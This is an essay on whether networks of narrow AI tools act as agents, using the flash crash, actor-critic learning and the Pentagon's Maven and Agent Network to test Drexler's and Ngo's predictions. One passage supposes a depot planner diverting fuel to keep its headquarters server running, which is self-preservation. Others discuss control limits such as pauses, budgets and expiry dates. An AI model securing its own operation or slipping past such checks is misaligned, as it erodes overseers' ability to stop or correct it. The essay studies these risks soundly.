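Cutting the north road is a simple way to apply Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because the same order then has a different effect.

A fixed pipeline that sends trucks up the north road every morning will keep sending them whatever changes elsewhere, so it doesn't adapt. Adding more fixed tools doesn't change this. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that parts whose rules never respond to changes elsewhere can't together form an agent, except in the trivial sense in which a system indifferent to every outcome counts as one. One condition of the proof is that the description of the whole must not lump different inputs together. Suppose a pipeline uses the road when the river is high and the ferry when it is low. An observer who left the river's level out of the description would see the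 pipeline switch routes with the seasons and might think it was adapting.

This guarantee holds when the connected tools are fixed, and it supports Drexler's 2019 position. It no longer applies once one of the tools learns. It also doesn't cover the combined system of a pipeline and an engineer who rewrites it after every failure, because the engineer adapts the pipeline.

In the price mechanism, the coordinator that sets the price fails the test by itself, but the arrangement as a whole passes, at least for trucks. The coordinator would go on raising the price even if higher prices somehow attracted more requests. In the earlier example, bidding for seven trucks gave the resupply service four and the strike service three. Suppose the enemy digs in, so that shells do less damage, and the strike service now values *y* trucks at 6*y* − *y*² instead of 10*y* − *y*². The price settles at 2, and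 the resupply service gets five trucks and the strike service two. No other split has a higher total value, so the headquarters has adjusted correctly to the change even though the coordinator has no information about shells.

The rule for combining members' choices can affect whether a group behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen weighed the pollution level at home against the harm from the world total. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, then tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as a single agent.

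| Voting rule | Prediction error, compared with assuming that nothing changes |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 95% lower |
| The median vote wins | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, but it suggests that a safety review of the five tools at headquarters would have to include whatever combines their outputs. The same parts may or may not act as a unit, depending on how their outputs are combined.

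The depot loop passes the test and counts as an agent, but only with its log, a text file that lets later calls respond to what earlier calls achieved. The loop's planner is a language model with fixed parameters, and Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent, since after training it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, which counts any AI system that plans, acts and takes in the results in a loop as an agent. Rule-based automation can qualify, and the depot loop without its log does. This criterion is easier to check, but it doesn't distinguish a system that finds the ferry from one that keeps driving to the same hole in the road.

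A weakness of the causal test is that its result depends on which variables the tester includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a coarser or finer description may change whether the test finds an agent. Someone who examines a month of calls to the depot planner sees a system that keeps the depot full despite interference, while a single call shows only a question and an answer. A developer who certifies each service separately is examining single calls.

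### Harm without an aim

Connected systems can also cause damage that no part of them is meant to cause. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, an event known as the flash crash. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed the same events in *The Flash Crash*, using records that identified the account behind every trade.

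At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which track a broad index of US shares and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's figures for 14 seconds at the worst point. High-frequency traders handled more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

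Because the selling program followed volume, this trading made it sell faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has appeared. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1%. By then, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day.

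A safeguard at the exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

The selling program's task was limited to selling a set amount. The firms that bought from it also limited how much they held. In the later journal version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the net holdings of the high-frequency traders and similar intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the fund wanted to sell. Such limits protect a firm from ruin, but they also meant that these firms together couldn't absorb the sale, which probably made the market less stable.

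High-frequency traders' buying and selling also had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three days before it. A regulator who had tested their programs on an ordinary day would have seen much the same behaviour and had no reason to worry. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". Researchers still disagree about how aggressively the fund's program sold.

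A five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini because nothing in the market was working to bring prices down. The depot loop, however, resumes after a pause and finds another road if its own is blocked. People who monitor connected systems could use this difference as a rough test. If a harmful pattern stops after a pause, it probably came from interaction, and automatic brakes may be enough to control it. If it comes back by a different route, something in the system probably has an aim, and somebody has to find and change it.

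### Aims that come from coupling

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss abilities and goals that a group has but its members lack. One termite can't build a mound, and it would be odd to say that it was trying to, but we can predict the colony's behaviour well by assuming that it has that goal. Hammond and colleagues suggest that narrow AI tools could combine in a similar way. For example, some moderation programs on a social network might only increase engagement and others only filter out unpopular content, yet together they might steadily shift users' political views.

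The clearest proven case is a common design in reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The critic predicts the reward each action would bring, and training scores it only on accuracy. The actor picks an action, and training scores it only on the critic's prediction. Suppose the reward is tonnes delivered, and the critic predicts 25 for the north road and 15 for the ferry, so the actor picks the road. The enemy cuts the road and nothing arrives. The critic learns from its error to predict zero for the road, and the actor switches to the ferry. Together they act to maximise deliveries, even though the actor had no information about the road and the critic never chose a route.

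Kenton and colleagues use this actor-critic design to show that analysing one part alone can mislead. Training rewards the critic only for accurate predictions, so an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to influence the world. The actor and critic together do try to influence it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, it is accurate to describe the pair as one agent that maximises reward. Hammond and colleagues add that the pair can learn long-term planning even though the actor is short-sighted and the critic is passive.

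Engineers build actor-critic systems to do this, so the proof doesn't show that aims will appear where nobody wants them. Drexler himself called that possibility a real concern. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and of no example anywhere that posed an obvious risk. They describe their discussion of the subject as quite speculative.

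Later experiments have begun to measure when groups of language models act as an integrated unit and when they remain a loose collection. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), instructing the models to consider what the others were thinking moved groups from disorder towards stable behaviour with a shared goal. Effective groups needed both agreement on the goal and different contributions from different members. According to the study, it will take more work to establish when this happens across tasks. Together with the 25 agents that drew a collage on their shared canvas, these results suggest that language models don't yet form a unit very readily, but that the right instructions can move them towards it.

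Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents which depend on each other could come to protect the group, even if no single agent protects itself. This would take little in the depot loop. Suppose the log records that deliveries stop whenever the headquarters' server loses power. A planner choosing the most useful next step might then send a truck of diesel to the server's generator. The system would have started to secure its own operation, without any component having an interest in surviving or the planner needing the kind of hidden aim that the reward-seeking studies looked for.

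Parts can also do harm by combining their abilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that sets of capabilities that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

### Safety as a property of the system

Engineers met this problem long before AI. In an interview with MIT News, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, traces the field of system safety to aerospace engineers working on American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* states that "safety is a system property, not a component property". *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work, explains her reasoning that accidents usually come from several incidents and unintended interactions rather than the failure of one component.

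The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and some of them died. Part of its software came from an older model, the Therac-20, where the same faults had hurt nobody because separate hardware locks prevented overdoses. An inspector could not have told from the software alone whether it was safe. Similarly, a truck scheduler may be harmless if headquarters officers check its timetable but dangerous if the timetable goes straight to the drivers.

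Leveson's remedy is to set and enforce constraints on the behaviour of the whole system. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book, stresses that communication is critical for handling any emergent property. At the river, one constraint might be that no fuel truck is on the bridge within an hour of a strike there. Neither the target ranker nor the truck scheduler can enforce this alone, because each has only half of the information, but a simple program that reads both schedules can. Enforcing a constraint on the whole system therefore requires a view of the whole but not always general understanding, though somebody still has to realise that the constraint is necessary.

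Drexler's defenders can accept all of this and reply that a modular system gives people more places to intervene than a single trained agent. Officers can read the depot loop's log, edit its file, replace its planner or switch off its timer. They can also compare the next steps proposed by planners from two suppliers and send any disagreement to a colonel. The flash crash supports the defenders in one respect, because the exchange stopped a runaway process without understanding any of the programs involved. Hammond and colleagues recommend enforced pauses and a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, and Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers.

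The reply is stronger on stopping than on inspection. Any single message in the depot loop looks harmless, so an inspector has to judge the series. A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how a series can go wrong while every step looks acceptable. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they asked it the same ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might well accept the average loss of about 6% per rewrite. Current models would probably lose much less, and a reviewer can avoid the problem by comparing every version with the original.

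Pausing the system in the middle of a river crossing could leave half a convoy on the bridge under fire, so designers have to decide in advance where it can safely stop. Trading programs act faster than any person can react, so the exchange's safeguard had to be automatic. Armies that automate their decisions for speed may face the same problem.

### Limits that hold for the whole

Total budgets add up. If one loop can use at most 100 truckloads and another at most 150, together they can't use more than 250, however they interact, provided that neither can get more from elsewhere. Emergencies make these budgets hard to set. Suppose the depot needs 20 truckloads on a normal day and 60 during heavy fighting. A 30-day budget of 600 covers normal use, but heavy fighting would exhaust it in ten days. A budget of 1,800 covers the worst case but leaves 1,200 spare truckloads in a quiet month, which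 the loop could use for things nobody wanted. A total budget also doesn't limit speed. The fund's program had a fixed total of 75,000 contracts, and much of the harm came from how fast it sold them. Limiting it to a fixed number per minute, instead of a share of trading, would have kept it from speeding up, but the fund would have had to accept a slower sale on busy days.

A fixed interface limits the kinds of action a system can take. If the depot planner can only choose one of three routes and a number of trucks from zero to five, it has 18 possible answers, and engineers can check them all. None of those answers is an order for an artillery strike, so the loop can't order one however long it runs. But ten calls in a row allow about 3.6 trillion sequences (18 to the power of 10), too many for the engineers to check. The planner also can't use the ferry unless somebody listed it. A free-text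 field would let it suggest unlisted routes, but the engineers could no longer check every answer.

Denying services a shared memory prevents them from building a long plan across many calls. It also removes much of their ability to replan, as with the depot planner that has no log and keeps using the blocked road. This limit is harder to enforce than it sounds, because the world itself can serve as a memory. Termites coordinate partly by responding to what other termites have already built. Similarly, a planner with no log can still read the depot's fuel gauge, which reflects everything that earlier calls delivered. Engineers could remove the gauge too, but then the planner wouldn't know when the depot needed fuel.

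An expiry date limits how long a system can run, and it reduces capability less than the other limits do. Suppose the depot's file is valid for one week and only an officer can renew it. The hourly loop can then make at most 168 calls, and send at most 840 truckloads, before a person has to look at it again. Until then, it can still keep its log and choose the ferry. The limit also works for a hundred connected services, as long as they all stop at the same time and none of them can renew the file or start a replacement. It is weaker if the officer signs without reading the log, as may happen after thirty weeks of renewing the same file without incident.

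## Who does the integrating in military AI

An officer who has to renew the depot's file can stop the loop, but only while the army sees a reason to keep an officer in that job. Drexler and Ngo made opposite predictions about this in 2019.

Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. A computer can launch a defensive missile faster than any person can, so he expects competition to push armies to hand such decisions to computers. Traders in fast markets face the same pressure. High-level strategic decisions have higher stakes, are less urgent, and often lack a clear measure of success, so leaders have both the time and good reason to think them through. They can also benefit from an AI system without letting it decide, because a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer a set of excellent options.

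A planner might find three ways to take a port. Plan A would take three days and lose 400 lives, plan B would take six days and lose 150, and plan C would take seven days and lose 300. The planner can discard C, because B is faster and loses fewer lives. Choosing between A and B requires a judgement about whether finishing three days sooner is worth 250 more deaths, and Drexler leaves that judgement to the general. Economists call A and B Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available plan improves on either in one respect without being worse in another. Drexler recommends this standard because a planner has uncertain information about what people prefer.

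Events might move too fast for that kind of choice. Drexler replies that a strategy people choose slowly can still include very fast responses. American planners, for example, have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for a swift counterstrike. He also suggests that a leader with only a minute could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct, and that an approved strategy could give the machines great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. With this last suggestion he concedes a lot, because control matters most in those circumstances. He thinks such surprises will be rare for leaders who have had superb advice beforehand. He expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them.

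In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo imagines a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Ngo sees no reason for the company to have a chief executive who can't improve on either system. He expects companies to consolidate their narrow systems into a single system that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

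Drexler's exception still allows for Ngo's prediction. A chief executive answers to a board and a general answers to a government, so wanting to stay in charge may not be enough to keep them there. Ngo's argument is strongest where a single number measures success. If a board cares only about the share price, an adviser can rank every plan from best to worst, which leaves the chief executive no options to choose between. Wars involve several kinds of loss, so a general has more to decide. But a headquarters that judged itself by how many targets it struck each day would be much more like the company in Ngo's argument.

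### From a white dot to a shared map

The best documented attempt to combine narrow military tools is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for finding and striking targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to Lawfare, a startup received $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage for the first demonstration. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

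Better detectors alone did not solve the problem. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the original idea "correct but insufficient". Analysts still had to work with PowerPoint slides and switch between eight disconnected screens. Stanley was defending his own programme, but Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, describes much the same difficulty. In an interview quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Cukor said people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

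The platform that followed put the detectors' findings, the positions of friendly forces and the available weapons on one map. Google had left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Stanley said the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

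Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, before the war with Iran began on 28 February. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This is good evidence that the platform has spread, but weaker evidence that officers prefer it, because some of them had no choice. From July, the Marine Corps required every unit to file its operational reports through an application inside Maven.

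### What joins the layers

Maven has several layers, and each does a different part of the work.

| Layer | What it does | What it adds to integration |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Mark vehicles and other objects in images | Little by themselves |
| Shared data model | Links all the records about one real thing | Lets different tools refer to the same bridge |
| Workflow software | Passes a target from analyst to commander to firing unit | Fixes the order of steps and compares weapons |
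| Language models | Answer questions, summarise and suggest courses of action | Combine material that nobody arranged in advance |
| Human approval | Checks labels, chooses options and orders strikes | Settles trade-offs |

Palantir calls its data model the Ontology. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, quotes the company's description of it as "an operational layer" that connects datasets and models to real facilities and equipment. A satellite database might list a bridge by its coordinates, an engineers' spreadsheet might call it Bridge 14, and a truck schedule might show it as a stop on a route. Somebody has to record that all three entries refer to the same bridge before any program can detect that a planned strike conflicts with a planned convoy. A very simple program can then flag the conflict, but it can't determine whether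 the headquarters should destroy the bridge.

Linking records on this scale is a large job. In 2024, the version of Maven at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. People also change how they work to suit the data model. Units using the new Marine Corps application enter structured data points instead of writing reports, and software combines the entries on a dashboard (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Designers therefore do some of the integration when they choose the fields. A lieutenant who suspects that the local mayor is about to change sides can put that in a written report, but a form may have no field for it.

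The workflow layer is close to a fixed pipeline. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target that a detector has found and compares nearby weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. A recommendation algorithm can rank the weapons. The workflow doesn't require an AI with broad knowledge, because Army doctrine had already set the order of the steps.

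Language models are a later addition. A former Maven technology chief says they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. One anonymous official credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS bases part of its account on unpublished Palantir documents and demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed planned features. So the tools exist, but it is much less clear how much commanders rely on them.

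A contract dispute offers some evidence of how much Maven depends on its language model. Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language abilities until the company refused to drop terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and DefenseScoop reported that officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off its models by October. A supplier's terms evidently restrict the whole system only while the buyer keeps using that supplier's part. Officials said that replacing the model would take a lot of work, but they did not expect to rebuild the platform. This suggests that Maven's integration depends more on the data model and the workflow than on any particular language model. But the replacement would also be a general model, so the dispute doesn't show that Maven could do the same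 work without one.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for what Maven can do comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people, its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

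The comparison is hard to check. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and observed one development exercise. The study leaves out details of how Maven works in operations because the military still uses it, so readers can't tell exactly what "match" covers. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. The count of 20 people also excludes staff at the at least 21 companies that helped develop the system in 90-day cycles. A 2026 summary from CSET repeats the figures without mentioning that they come from exercises.

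Still, the study suggests which jobs Maven replaces. Without it, people had to gather the data, match weapons to targets and request permission by hand. Most of that work is carrying information between parts of the staff, which a shared data model can do. Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, but the exercises had not achieved this. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

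The Iran war was a much larger trial. Harper quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told Tech Policy Press that the pace was not necessarily due to AI. When Al-Monitor (2026) asked in April how Maven had performed, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment. The number of strikes doesn't show how many targets Maven found, how many were on lists that people had drawn up earlier, or how many were mistakes.

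### Thirty-three apps in two weeks

Integration is easier to see at Transportation Command, which had used DART to plan movements to the Gulf in 1990. At the start of the Iran war, it moved data specialists onto the floor of its operations centre. Officers brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to produce a first working tool. Vincent reports that they built about 33 apps in two weeks and connected all of them to Maven.

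One app read hundreds of pages of incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect the command's work, such as new restrictions on flying over a country. Another answered the commander's morning question about what had happened in the past 24 hours, listing movements and delays in about 15 seconds. That job had previously taken four or five people several hours. These figures come from the command's own chief data and AI officer.

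The arrangement resembles Drexler's idea of services that build other services when a gap appears. The officers noticed what was missing, which is the step Drexler's account explains least, and the specialists built the missing tools. Each app had a narrow job, and neither group needed an AI system that understood the whole war.

As far as the public record shows, people in the commands also made the larger trade-offs. When Iran obstructed shipping near the Strait of Hormuz, Transportation Command sent aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel across more sites. Its commander, General Randall Reed, describes working out sources of supply with the head of Central Command and getting help from commands in Europe and the Pacific. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed says "smart" systems gave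 the commands a common picture and helped them develop options faster.

Logistics remains much less integrated than targeting. Stanley told the September conference that the Pentagon was "not good at" connecting its supply chains, from procurement onwards, for wars that last 90 or 180 days. He is Maven's main advocate, so this admission deserves more weight than his praise for the system. CSET found that software was not the main obstacle in ammunition supply or the planning of daily air missions. Much of the necessary data sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, where no shared system can read it. A more intelligent planner would have the same trouble until somebody made the data available.

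### Agents that offer options

The Pentagon has begun to give AI agents more of the integration work. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders "within seconds", according to its press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. "DOW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies technology for coordinating the agents.

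According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon's January strategy had listed the project under "AI-driven kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). The wording may have changed more than the design. Either way, the release is evidence of what officials intend, and it contains a promise of testing but no results.

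As the release describes it, Agent Network offers something close to Drexler's menu of options, with a machine deciding what goes on the menu. If the agents find 40 possible responses to an enemy movement and present three, the commander chooses among those three, but the agents have already ruled out the other 37. Under Drexler's standard, the three should have different advantages, like plans A and B for the port. If the agents favour speed, all three may be fast and bloody. The release doesn't explain how the agents choose. Unlike Drexler's bounded planner, Agent Network has no set end and keeps looking for new developments without waiting for a request.

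Agent Network's agents are a small part of what the Pentagon has to supervise. Stanley's testimony mentions more than 60,000 AI agents that staff had deployed through a general-purpose platform. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person about five working years. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that an intelligence security official with no direct connection to Agent Network said governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

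Thunderforge is meant to bring AI agents into military planning for whole regions, which happens at a higher level of command than targeting. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI as lead contractor. It would test Drexler's prediction better than a targeting tool would, but an announcement is not evidence of how well it performs. In a paper arguing for such agents, Scale AI compares them to a chess player who gets three moves for each of the opponent's. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this argument, which assumes that all three moves are good.

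A more basic problem is communicating intent clearly across a scattered team of soldiers and machines. Army researchers working on COA-GPT, an experimental tool for drafting courses of action, consider this a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Their current answer is to let leaders sketch on a shared map. A sketch can show where to cross a river but not why the city's goodwill matters. This limitation lends some support to Ngo's claim that shared understanding is hard to divide among components.

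### How much an approval proves

All of these systems keep a person in charge of the final decision, at least formally. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person may lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a faster process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

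Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. Mysyshyn accepts that a human presses the button but doubts that pressing it matters much, so Cooper's statement doesn't answer the objection. Pentagon policy has required since 2012 that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a 2023 update kept the requirement. The wording is loose enough that both sides can claim to comply.

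A better reply is that the time savings may come from work that involved no judgement. If Cukor's estimate is right, a two-week targeting process contained only about ten hours of analysis. Software that did all the collecting could cut the two weeks to half a day without changing the analysis. The older process wasn't always careful either, since some drone footage was never watched. CSIS agrees that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

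That reply works for only some of Stanley's figures. He testified that Maven cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours, which leaves time for thought. He also claimed that targeting timelines had been compressed "from days into seconds". Cukor estimated that a two-day process contained nearly an hour and a half of analysis, which can't fit into a few seconds. Stanley may have meant only one step, but then the figure shows little about the whole process.

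The number of strikes doesn't settle the matter, because the time available for each target depends on how many teams shared the work. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, day and night. One team working alone would have had four minutes for each, while a hundred teams could have spent seven hours. In the testimony, the press release and the conference remarks, officials gave times for the process and totals for the campaign, but not the number of reviewers, the time each spent on a proposal or how many proposals they rejected.

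A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad target if the data on the screen is wrong. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to Klare. He cites a *New York Times* report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor describes the building as a former military complex. Neither account establishes that Maven or any other AI proposed the target, but the case illustrates a danger of shared data. If a record still lists a school as a barracks, the ranking tool, the language model and the approving officer may all rely on the same mistake, and the officer's approval then provides no check on it.

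Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should examine not only how autonomous a system is, but also how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. An army could also test its reviewers by planting 50 known errors among 1,000 practice proposals and counting how many they catch. A team that rejected only two of the errors, rather than 45, would be approving proposals without exercising control over them.

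### The commander and the missing staff

Drexler's prediction about authority has held so far, and in targeting people have formally kept even more of it than he expected. He thought competition would lead militaries to leave fast tactical decisions to machines, but US officials insist on human approval for each strike. Ngo's prediction of consolidation has come true for the software. Maven has absorbed many other platforms, and its users range from operators in the field to the President. But it has consolidated information and routine steps, while Ngo expected a system that makes the decisions. His argument also assumes that leaders can't improve on the machine's advice. The published figures don't show whether that is true, because they don't compare commanders' choices with the software's.

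Nearly all of this evidence concerns operations, the level between a single shot and the purpose of a war. Maven helped choose thousands of targets over 38 days. Deciding whether to attack Iran, or what terms to accept for ending the war, is strategy in Drexler's sense. The public record contains no sign that anyone has handed such decisions to an AI system, and very little about how AI advice influences them.

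If the exercise figures are even roughly right, Ngo's reasoning applied first to the clerks and analysts below the commander, who lost their places because they could not improve on software that gathers data. The commander remains but now depends on a much smaller staff to find out what the software has missed. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study with funding from the Pentagon's AI office, Jensen recommends small, fast staffs but also wants human experts to verify the machines' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. Twenty people can check some of the recommendations, but they can't do by hand the work that used to take 2,000 if the networks fail.
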